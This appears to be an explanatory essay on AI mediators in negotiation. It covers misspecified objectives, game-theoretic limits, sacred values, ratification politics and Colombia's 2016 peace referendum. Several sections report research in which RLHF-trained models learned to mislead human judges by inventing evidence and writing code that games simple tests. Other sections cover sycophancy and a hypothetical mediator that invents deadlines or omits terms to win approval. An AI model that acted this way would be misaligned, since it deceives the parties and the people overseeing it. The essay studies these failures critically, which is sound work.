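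### Paying for listed terms with unlisted ones

In the border dispute, the error has a cause. Draft X scores well partly because it sacrifices the villages. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this kind of dependence. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

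- the person is better off with more of any attribute, mentioned or not;
- all the attributes draw on a shared resource, so that once it is used up, more of one means less of another;
- the objective rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest, and the machine pushes it as high as it will go;
- pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, leads to an outcome that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible outcomes above any given level of utility is compact);
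- at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

They prove that optimisation will then eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee, so without it some incomplete objectives avoid the loss.

Suppose A cares equally about customs revenue, $r$, and the safety of its villages, $v$, so that its interest value is $r + v$, but it lists only revenue. There is a limit on how far safety can fall, and B will make only limited concessions, so $r^2 + v^2$ cannot exceed 100.

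| Revenue (the stated score) | Village safety | A's interest value |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first, trading safety for revenue makes A slightly better off. After that, each increase in the score harms A, more and more quickly. If having no deal is worth 12 to A, the agreement becomes worse for A than no deal once revenue passes about 9.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a simulated system for recommending online content. A developer who tested the mediator only on the early, small increases in the score would conclude that it worked.

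A negotiation adds a second party with its own demands. Giving B something that A left off its list doesn't lower A's score, so this is the easiest concession for a system to make. Draft X gets its high total from this exchange. A system can find it without any information about the villages, because drafts that put B's troops in the hills score higher than drafts that don't.

The theorem does not fit every settlement. An apology, for example, may be easy for the other side to give and may use up no shared resource. A mediator that chooses from 16 drafts also falls far short of maximising its objective. So the theorem shows the direction in which hard optimisation leads, but not how far a particular system has gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid the loss by revising the objective as the work proceeds, provided they can see how the attributes they left out are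 changing.

### Changing the judgement instead of the draft

So far, the score has depended only on the draft's text. In practice, a party judges a draft after discussing it with the mediator, so the score also depends on the mediator's messages, $m$, and becomes $s_i(x, m)$. A system can raise this score by finding a better draft, $x$, or by keeping the same draft and finding more effective messages. But how well the draft serves the party's interests, $u_i(x)$, depends on its terms and hardly at all on how the mediator described them.

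An AI mediator could win A over to draft X by framing it as "80% of what you asked for", leaving the hills out of its summary, or telling A that B will walk out at midnight. If these tactics raise acceptance and developers train on acceptance, training will favour them even if nobody programs them in.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that this can happen by accident. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a reward model to predict people's judgements and then training a language model to score well on it. Wen and colleagues used it on two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote computer programs. They then paid 35 readers and 10 student programmers to judge whether the outputs were right, with a bonus for accuracy. The readers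 had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Reward during training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
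| Programming | Passing two simple tests, much like those people write | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks, but it made them better at seeming right. They invented evidence, chose convenient quotations and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests people thought to try. Readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the judges were not slacking. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which points to the reward as the cause.

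The models are now old, and people are easier to persuade under a short time limit. A party to a serious dispute would have more than ten minutes, though mistakes are also easier to miss in a long agreement than in a short program. Whether a deal serves someone is also a different question from whether an answer about a passage is correct.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, come closer to that question. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of what happened next, such as the shopper finding that the new television lacked the resolution they needed. Simulated customers supplied the training ratings, and 200 real people then tested the chatbots.

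A shopper who bought nothing scored 0 for utility, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product earned up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Training | Rating at once (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

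A shopper's no-deal value is the value of buying nothing. People advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings therefore did worse, on average, than if they had all bought nothing, though at the time they were as satisfied as the others. The same thing happened to A with draft X, but here it was measured in real people, although the products they shopped for were imaginary.

Selection can also apply to each message a mediator sends. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with AI systems designed to change their minds. In some conversations, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With open models, this moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and cut the share of accurate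 claims by 2.22 points. With commercial models, it moved opinions by only a further 0.63 points on average.

These effects are modest, and the false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasive systems worked mostly by giving people a lot of information, and they became less accurate as they gave more. A party whose mediator makes 20 relevant claims a minute may have trouble noticing which ones are wrong.

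The persuasion also partly wore off. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36% and 42% of the original change in their opinions. That is a surprisingly durable effect for a political survey, but the same fading would be a problem in a settlement, because the agreement would still bind a party that had moved more than halfway back to its old view.

### Flattery

Pleasing people is another way to win approval, and it can work against a settlement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI system. Some got a sycophantic version, which endorsed what they had done about as readily as leading commercial models do. They were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to a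 more neutral version. They also trusted the system more and rated its answers 9% higher. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these results.

Developers who train an AI mediator on approval need to define what they mean by it. A mediator trained on how much the parties like it may harden their positions, while one trained on whether they sign may oversell the draft. Students in Bergen and Kraus's first experiment often commented that the AI mediator was "too positive".

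Researchers disagree about how far approval training causes flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when selection makes any bad trait more common. Let $g$ be 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it does not, and let $q$ be the share of outputs that score no higher than this one. When a system keeps the best of $N$ outputs, the probability that the winner has the trait changes by

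$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(g,\, q^{N-1}\bigr).$$

The covariance is positive when drafts with the trait tend to have high values of $q^{N-1}$. With 100 drafts, that value is about 0.37 at the 99th percentile and 0.00003 at the 90th, so whether the winner has the trait depends almost entirely on the drafts at the very top of the ranking. If 5% of all drafts contain a hidden concession but half of the top-scoring ones do, about half of the winners will contain one. An audit of ordinary drafts would therefore greatly underestimate how often the winning draft has this problem.

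Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, reward models gave higher average scores to agreeing with the user than to correcting the mistake. Selecting more strongly for high scores then produced more flattery on those questions and less on the others. Selecting for approval can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on which answers people reward.

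That may explain why Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that preference training had so little overall effect on sycophancy. They followed three families of open models through each stage of training and measured sycophancy with three tests. After learning from example conversations, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A developer who drops preference training would therefore probably still have a sycophantic model.

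The average also hides the cases that matter most in a dispute. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human preferences and found only a weak overall preference for agreement, much of it in cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer on Chatbot Arena was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the margin was −2.3 points, so the preference depends on who is judging and what they have been asked to do. People in a dispute make many such claims, and a mediator trained on a collection that favors agreement with them would learn to agree with each person in private.

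Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points. An AI mediator that has interviewed a party has such a profile and needs it to find good trades, so designers can't simply remove it.

### If the parties know what they are signing

A serious objection to this argument is that nobody in a real dispute has the interest scores listed in the table for drafts X and Y. If A reads draft X, understands it and signs, an outsider who insists that it is worth only 40 to A is substituting a guess for A's own decision. A knows more about its needs than any mediator does and has to live with the result. A system that overruled people based on its own estimate of their interests would also make errors, and the parties would have less chance to stop it. On this view, informed acceptance is the best evidence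 of a party's interests.

The objection is right about who should decide, and it has some support as a claim about evidence. Among the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study whose chatbot was trained with hindsight, immediate ratings tracked how well the shoppers had done. Among those who used the other chatbot, ratings had no detectable relation to how well they had done. People were decent judges of their interests when they had honest information. But the average rating was almost the same in both groups, so a developer who saw only the ratings could not have told which group was judging well.

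The argument therefore depends first on full information, which includes more than the wording of the draft. A party has to understand what the terms will probably lead to and what would happen without them. Readers in Wen and colleagues' study had the whole passage and a financial stake in the answer, but still accepted most of the wrong answers once the model had learned to argue well.

The party must also be free to refuse. Finland's signature on the 1944 armistice was evidence only that the terms were better than occupation. When a mediator invents a deadline, it changes only what the party believes about its alternatives, so acceptance doesn't show even that the deal is better than walking away. Some people also give in by temperament, as the accommodating parties in the AgentMediation simulations were told to do.

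A complete list of issues is harder to secure than either of the other conditions. A could study every clause of draft X and still not think of the villages, because the clauses cover where B's troops may go, not what lies below. Economists have long argued that contracts are always incomplete, since nobody can foresee every situation and writing terms for all of them would be too expensive. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares these contracts to the objectives people give machines, and treats the gaps as a fundamental problem rather than a sign of poor engineering. If that is right, no party ever fully meets this condition, though it can come closer in a dispute over a refund than in one over a border.

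Finally, whoever accepts must have the authority to decide for the people whose interests are at stake. Sadat and Begin could make peace between their own countries, but their informed signatures on the plan for Palestinian self-government were weak evidence of what Palestinians needed.

When these conditions hold, the objection succeeds, and a designer should trust a party's acceptance over any model's estimate of that party's interests. But an AI mediator affects several of these conditions, because it chooses what to explain, how urgent to sound and which issues to raise. Acceptance is better evidence about a mediator that developers have not trained to obtain it, just as an exam score is better evidence of what pupils know if they have not seen the questions.

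Even if A accepts a draft with full knowledge and no pressure, we can conclude only that A expects it to be better than no deal. Suppose the mediator amended draft X until it was worth 51 to A. A would be right to sign it if the only alternative was no deal, worth 50. But draft Y would have been worth 70. A could learn that only by seeing Y, and a system that keeps only the highest-scoring draft would never show it.

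## What parties leave out when they state their terms

Draft X served State A poorly because the state's list of terms did not mention the villages below the hills. The state may have overlooked them, but a party can also leave out something that matters because it misjudges the other side, wants to keep a priority secret, has not yet worked out what it wants, or has a concern that doesn't fit on a list of terms.

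### Assuming that the other side wants the opposite

*The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) shows how two sides that agree can still settle for less than both want. In its example, a company wants its staff to have more training so that it can move them between jobs, and the staff want more training to make their jobs more secure. The staff expect management to resist, so they ask for five days a year when they would like ten, which management would happily have given. An AI mediator that checks drafts against stated minimums will pass a draft with five days.

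Bazerman describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson, a psychologist who studies negotiation, in which both sides wanted the same outcome on two of the eight issues. Yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Negotiators who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side, so even they had learned little about what their counterparts wanted.

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most negotiators started out expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. It distinguishes two mistakes. In the fixed-sum error, people miss that the two sides care about different issues, and so overlook a trade. In the incompatibility error, they see a conflict over something both sides want. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so a mediator that is good at finding trades may not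 notice where the parties already agree.

In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments on what they call the lose-lose effect, in which two people with compatible interests settle on an outcome that is worse for both than another they could easily have reached. The parties may not dislike such an agreement, and may never learn of the better one. Some participants settled for less even after realising that their interests were compatible, so pointing out the overlap will not always be enough to prevent the effect.

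A party's opinion of a term can also depend on who proposed it. Bazerman reports a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked two groups about the same proposal for reducing nuclear and other arms. Of the people who thought it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% said it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union, while only 27% of those who thought it came from the American president, Ronald Reagan, said it favoured the Soviet Union. An AI mediator that asks a party to rate the other side's offers may therefore record distrust of the other side as dislike of the terms. It could avoid some of this by presenting the terms as its own, if the parties trust it more than they trust each other.

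### Hiding priorities

A mediator that hears both sides in private can solve the training problem by asking each side how many days it wants, but this works less well when a party can gain by lying.

Suppose two business partners, Ana and Ben, are splitting up and have to divide their premises and client list. Ana values the clients at 60 points out of 100 and the premises at 40, and Ben's values are the reverse. If Ana takes the clients and Ben takes the premises, each gets 60. But Ana pretends to want the premises, hoping that Ben will pay her to give them up, and Ben does the same with the clients. A mediator that relies on these claims gives Ana the premises and Ben the clients. It records 60 points for each partner, but each actually gets 40. Either could object, but only by admitting to a bluff, and if a lawsuit would be worth only 30 to each, they may well sign.

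A cleverer mediator can't always get round this. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a limit that applies even to the simplest bargain, in which one person may sell one object to another. They assume that:

- the object is worth $v_1$ to the seller, somewhere between $a_1$ and $b_1$, and $v_2$ to the buyer, somewhere between $a_2$ and $b_2$, with some probability spread over the whole of each range;
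- each person knows their own value but only the odds of the other's, and the two values are independent;
- the ranges overlap, so nobody can tell in advance whether a sale is worthwhile;
- both people want to maximise their expected gain, and a given sum of money is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure can have all of the following properties:

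- Each person does best by being honest, provided the other is honest.
- Nobody expects to lose by taking part, whatever the object is worth to them.
- No outsider puts in money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and never otherwise.

It is hard to give both parties a reason to report their true values. One way is to charge the buyer the value that the seller reports and pay the seller the value that the buyer reports. Neither party then gains by lying, because each party's report affects whether the sale happens but not the price that party faces. But if the object is worth 40 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and somebody else has to supply the missing 30.

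The general proof looks at the people with least to gain from a sale, the seller with the highest possible value and the buyer with the lowest. Let $U_1(b_1)$ and $U_2(a_2)$ be their expected gains, and let $F_1(t)$ and $F_2(t)$ be the chances that the seller's and buyer's values are no higher than $t$. If reports are honest, sales are efficient and no outsider pays, then

$$U_1(b_1) + U_2(a_2) = -\int_{a_2}^{b_1} \bigl(1 - F_2(t)\bigr)\,F_1(t)\,dt < 0.$$

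So at least one of these two people must expect to lose and would refuse to take part. The integral without its minus sign is the smallest subsidy that would solve the problem. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy is 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales fall through. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an object at between 0 and 100. Each names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both bargain strategically, the seller asks for two-thirds of their own value plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of their own value plus about 8. If the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the seller asks for 51.7, the buyer offers 48.3, and they miss a gain of 20. They trade only if the object is worth at least 25 more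 to the buyer than to the seller.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better on average in this example. This procedure loses about 44% of worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gain, because the lost sales are the least valuable ones. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proves more generally that if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, the parties can keep at least half of the possible gain despite their private information.

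The theorem covers AI mediators because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining procedure, a designer could build another that takes people's true values, plays the strategies they would have used and reaches the same outcome. Any limit on what procedures based on honest reports can achieve therefore also applies to all other procedures. More rounds, private conversations and better questions don't remove the limit if the mediator depends on what strategic parties choose to reveal. The mediator's designer can accept some missed deals, find a subsidy, compel people to take part or look for evidence that the parties don't control, such as accounts and market prices.

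The limit depends on the assumptions about what values the parties might have. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale, and neither side has a reason to lie. But if there is even a small chance of every value in between, full efficiency is impossible again.

Adding issues to a negotiation can make agreement easier, depending on which issues they are and who controls them at the start. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two people who can trade two different assets for money. Efficient trade is possible if each person owns one asset and the two are worth more together than separately, because both people may be keen to complete the pair. It is also possible if one person owns both assets and they partly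 duplicate each other, because the owner may be happy to part with one. Switching the two ownership arrangements makes efficient trade impossible again.

### Preferences that take shape during the talks

Even an honest statement of priorities can go out of date. Thompson and Hastie found that negotiators did most of their learning about the other side within the first few minutes, and that those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In another paper, Thompson and Hastie (1990) analysed what people said as they thought aloud during a negotiation, and found that beginners' false beliefs did not necessarily harm their results if the conversation corrected them early. A system that collects terms on a form before the parties have spoken will record these false beliefs before conversation can correct them.

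People also learn about their own preferences during a dispute. Hale and Gratch found that many sellers in the jersey dispute ranked the issues differently after the argument. Bergen and Kraus designed their AI mediator to encourage this kind of reflection. They instruct it to ask about ideal arrangements, boundaries, past experiences and what success would mean, so that people can "articulate and clarify their own preferences". Someone who has never thought about what success would mean will work out an answer during the conversation, and the wording of the question may influence that answer.

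A mediator needs to know why a party changed its answer, because the latest answer is not always the best one. If the staff ask for ten days of training after learning that management also wants ten, the new figure is better than the old one because it reflects a fact they didn't have before. If someone starts to care more about quiet hours because a mediator kept agreeing that noise is intolerable, there is less reason to prefer the new answer. The two changes may look the same in a list of scores.

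### Concerns that money makes worse

Point scores rest on the assumption that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another. But some people hold certain issues sacred, meaning that they treat them as moral commitments they will not trade for any benefit.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller Islamist group. Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer, but some also ruled out any trade over the issue, however much it would benefit their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

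The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal. They ran two experiments with each group, and the table shows one experiment per group.

| | Settlers | Refugees | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
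| With money | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years |
| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

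Each basic deal also led to two states. In some of the other experiments, the incentive was a life free of violence rather than money.

Among people who opposed a compromise but didn't treat the issue as sacred, the incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition, much as an economist would expect. It made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence, while the symbolic concession had the opposite effect on them. Among absolutist settlers, the concession cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to about a quarter of what they were under the basic deal. Among absolutist students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust.

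The symbolic concessions did not make people noticeably more confident that a deal would work, so their effect probably did not come from practical benefits. The deals were hypothetical, though, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to call a result statistically significant. The experiments are better evidence that incentives can backfire than of how large that effect would be with a real offer.

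With absolutists, a mediator that treats every refusal as a sign that the offer is too low could make matters worse each time it improves the offer. The mediator might never discover what would help, because a party's list of demands tends to cover what it wants to receive or keep and may leave out what it needs the other side to acknowledge. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. A former Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

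Ordinary bargaining can still be useful when sacred values are at stake, even in this conflict. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* estimated how the Israeli and Palestinian publics valued 256 possible deals, using representative samples of each. Both publics preferred 55 of the deals to the existing situation. The most popular included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Deals that created an independent Palestinian state with more territory were generally less popular. Most of the popular terms would improve daily life, which suggests that practical benefits still matter a great deal. But a deal that the public as a whole prefers may still enrage the people most willing to fight it.

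### Where a position ends and an interest begins

Looking for the interests behind a position is useful only if a mediator can identify them. In a 1996 critique, Chris Provis argued that positions and interests cannot be cleanly separated. A tenant may want a lower rent so that her children can finish the school year, and may want them to finish it so that they can keep their friends. Each aim is the interest behind the previous one, but it can also be a position that serves a further aim. If the mediator keeps asking why, the tenant will eventually say that she wants her family to be happy, which is true but too general to help in drafting a lease.

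When a position expresses a sacred value, it may also be the party's underlying interest. A refugee who regards the right of return as a matter of principle, for example, may not want it as a means to anything else, and a mediator who looks for the "real" need behind it is likely to cause offence.

Mediators can also guess wrong. According to *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts*, people tend to explain a negotiator's behaviour by personality when much of it comes from the person's bargaining position. A landlord may refuse to lower the rent because another tenant is ready to pay it. He looks stubborn to someone who doesn't know this. A mediator who makes the same mistake might try to satisfy his supposed need for respect when he only needs an offer that matches the other tenant's.

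A mediator can do useful work even though these criticisms rule out the idea that every party has one hidden list of true interests. It only has to find out whether some other term would suit a party as well as the one the party demanded, or better. The tenant can settle that by choosing between a discount and a longer lease at the present rent. If she takes the lease, the mediator's guess was good enough to act on, however far back her reasons go. Otherwise, she has corrected the guess before signing anything.

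There is also some evidence that outsiders are better than negotiators at seeing where two sides agree. In the experiments in *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. Greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate but made observers who favoured one side less accurate. Because the experiments compared outsiders' judgements with what negotiators believed about each other, they do not show that an outsider understands a party's needs better than the party does. A mediator therefore has good grounds for suggesting to two parties that they want the same thing, but much weaker grounds for telling either of them what it really wants.

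### How well language models infer priorities

AI systems can produce plausible accounts of people's motives. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, fill in planning templates that aid workers use when they negotiate for access to people in conflict zones. One template sets out the other side's unspoken values and motives. On a real, anonymised case, the average similarity between GPT-4's version and one by experienced practitioners was 0.92 out of 1. GPT-4 took seconds to do work that could take practitioners a week or more.

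The similarity score compares the general meaning of two texts, so it can't show whether either describes the other side's motives correctly. Two accounts of the same case may use similar language and still disagree about who wants what. Some of the 13 negotiators Ma and colleagues interviewed worried about Western bias in the models, and one said the key part of the job was touring the region and talking to different groups.

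When researchers assign the priorities themselves, they can measure how accurately a model infers them. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) used recorded conversations in which two people playing campers divided packages of food, water and firewood. Each person had a private ranking of the three, and with six possible orders, a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) identified the exact order 37.3% of the time. A much smaller model that Cui and Lin trained on the task identified the exact order 53.8% of the time and the top priority 76.2% of the time.

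Cui and Lin also tested whether the models' confidence was justified. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Giving all six orders the same probability scores 0.139. The large model scored 0.194, so a mediator would have done better to treat every order as equally likely than to rely on the model's confidence. The researchers estimated its probabilities by asking it five times and counting the answers, a crude method that may have made it look more overconfident than it was. A small model that they trained to state its probabilities directly scored 0.114.

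The models in these comparisons were far from the strongest available in 2026, and newer ones may do much better. Asking questions also helps. Bergen and Kraus's system, which could interview people, inferred their preferences more accurately than professional mediators did, whereas Cui and Lin's models could only read what others had said. But ranking three kinds of camping supplies is much easier than discovering that a government is worried about villages it has not mentioned.

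These tests also provide little evidence about parties who bluff. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines the offers people make with what they say, and estimates their preferences more accurately than a language model does alone. The paper leaves deception to later work. Its method assumes that people speak sincerely, so it would have taken Ana and Ben at their word.

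A correct inference may not lead to a better deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), AI negotiators that had been told their partner's preferences had a fairly accurate picture of those preferences by the middle of the negotiation, but it only weakly affected how they bargained. Cui and Lin found a similar gap in their small model. In 67 of the 116 decisions where it had correctly identified the other person's most likely priorities, it did something other than what its own beliefs supported.

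## Who accepts the agreement and what they think it says

An AI mediator could infer a government's priorities perfectly and still draft a treaty that the country rejects. The negotiators for a state or a rebel army are rarely the only people who must consent to a settlement, and others often have to live under its terms. Even people who consent may interpret the same words differently.

### Leaders who sign and voters who ratify

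*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Leaders negotiate a tentative agreement, and then each leader's constituents decide whether to ratify it. The constituents can only say yes or no, because both sides must ratify the same text and any change reopens the talks. Putnam uses "ratify" broadly. Trade unions, for example, can refuse to ratify an austerity programme by withholding the cooperation it needs.

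A side's *win-set* is the set of agreements that its constituents would ratify. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the win-sets of two countries, a draft $x$ survives only if it lies in both:

$$x \in W_A \cap W_B.$$

Suppose States A and B are dividing a disputed valley of 100 square kilometres.

| Who has to agree | What they will accept |
|---|---|
| A's leader | A gets at least 40 |
| A's voters | A gets at least 55 |
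| B's leader | A gets at most 60 |
| B's voters | A gets at most 65 |

The leaders would accept any border that gives A between 40 and 60 percent of the valley. They split it evenly, and A's voters reject the treaty because they want at least 55 percent. Everyone would have accepted a border that gave A between 55 and 60 percent, but a mediator who had spoken only to the leaders would have had no reason to look for one. If A's voters had insisted on 70 percent, no border would have worked.

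Putnam calls this kind of failure involuntary defection: a leader makes a promise in good faith and then can't deliver it. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports for tariffs, but Congress refused. In voluntary defection, a leader breaks a promise because he benefits from breaking it. The other side may struggle to tell which has happened, since a leader who has changed his mind can blame his parliament.

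Strict constituents can also be an advantage in bargaining. If B's leader knows that A's voters need 55, he has to offer at least that much to get a deal. During talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A leader whose voters would accept less has a reason to claim that they are strict too, so a mediator can't simply ask leaders what their publics will accept.

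Divisions within a country sometimes make agreement easier. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Putnam found that a minority in each government had already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped that minority prevail. The governments carried out nearly everything they had promised. A mediator that gives each state a single score would miss this kind of support within governments.

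### Colombia's two votes

In September 2016, after about four years of talks, the Colombian government signed a peace agreement with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a left-wing rebel group it had been fighting for 52 years. President Juan Manuel Santos put the agreement to a referendum on 2 October, and polls suggested it would pass easily. Voters rejected it by 50.2% to 49.8%, a gap of about 55,000 votes. Turnout was only 37%, so each side won the support of fewer than one in five registered voters.

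Crisis Group's *In the Shadow of "No"* (2017) attributes most of the No vote to followers of former president Álvaro Uribe, the right wing of the Conservative Party, and churchgoers who thought the agreement promoted "gender ideology", by which they meant an attack on the traditional family. The No campaign also told different groups different things, including that the state would cut pensions and that Colombia would turn into Venezuela, so the result is imperfect evidence of what voters thought of the actual terms.

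Many of those who had suffered most in Colombia's war wanted the peace deal. A Wilson Center report found that Yes won in all the areas where the fighting had been worst. Basset (2018), in *Keys to the Rejection of the Referendum for Peace in Colombia*, traces the No victory to poorer city districts, the outskirts of cities and mid-sized towns. Crisis Group notes that places with many displaced people clearly leaned towards Yes, but that the pattern is less clear with broader measures of suffering. City voters also had a stake in the deal, since former rebels would sit in their parliament.

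Opponents sent in more than 260 proposed changes. The table shows what happened to some of the most important.

| What opponents wanted | The revised agreement |
|---|---|
| Harsher punishment for war crimes, including prison | Defined the restrictions on offenders' liberty more precisely, but kept prison out of the sentences for those who confessed |
| No political office for war criminals until they had served their sentences | Still let them hold office |
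| FARC assets to go to victims | Required the FARC to hand over its assets for reparations |
| No constitutional status for the agreement | Dropped constitutional status for the agreement as a whole |
| Explicit protection of private property | Added it |

The FARC had said it would not give way on prison or on political office, which it saw as the whole point of exchanging an armed struggle for a peaceful one. Amnesty International's *Colombia* (2016) welcomed the greater clarity about sanctions. But Uribe wanted larger changes and a second referendum. The revised text might well have passed one, because the first result would have been reversed if about 28,000 voters had switched sides.

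Santos sent the revised accord to Congress instead, with the Constitutional Court's permission. According to the Associated Press article *Lower house OKs Colombian accord*, it had some 50 changes, and the Senate approved it by 75 votes to 0 after the opposition walked out. DW's *A historic peace in Colombia* (2016) gives the lower house vote as 130 to 0.

Within two months of losing a referendum, the agreement won unanimous approval, at least partly because different people were voting. Santos had a reasonable defence, because the referendum had given neither side a clear mandate and thousands of armed rebels were waiting to learn whether the war was over. But opponents complained that they had been unable to review the final text. In January 2017, Crisis Group warned that the agreement still lacked lasting political support and that a hostile government could deprive it of funding. The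 next year, Colombians elected Iván Duque, who had opposed the agreement, as president.

### Groups outside the agreement

Some opponents of peace agreements use violence rather than votes, unlike those who opposed Colombia's. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000, first published in 1997) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Some stay outside the agreement and attack it openly. Others sign it, then cooperate just enough to look sincere while they keep their forces ready. UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost an election in 1992 and went back to a war in which about 300,000 people died.

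Stedman sorts spoilers by what they want. *Limited* spoilers have a bounded demand, such as safety for their followers, and may join if they get it. *Greedy* spoilers ask for more whenever they risk little by asking. *Total* spoilers want all the power, and agree to compromises only to gain an advantage. In the peace processes Stedman studied, outside powers often offered spoilers concessions without considering whether this suited the particular group. A mediator programmed to answer each refusal with a better offer would make the same mistake. It might win over a limited spoiler, but a greedy one would learn to keep refusing.

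The label "spoiler" can be unfair because it assumes the peace is worth protecting. In an article summarised by the research service GSDRC, Newman and Richmond argue that imposed or badly designed peace processes can encourage spoiling.

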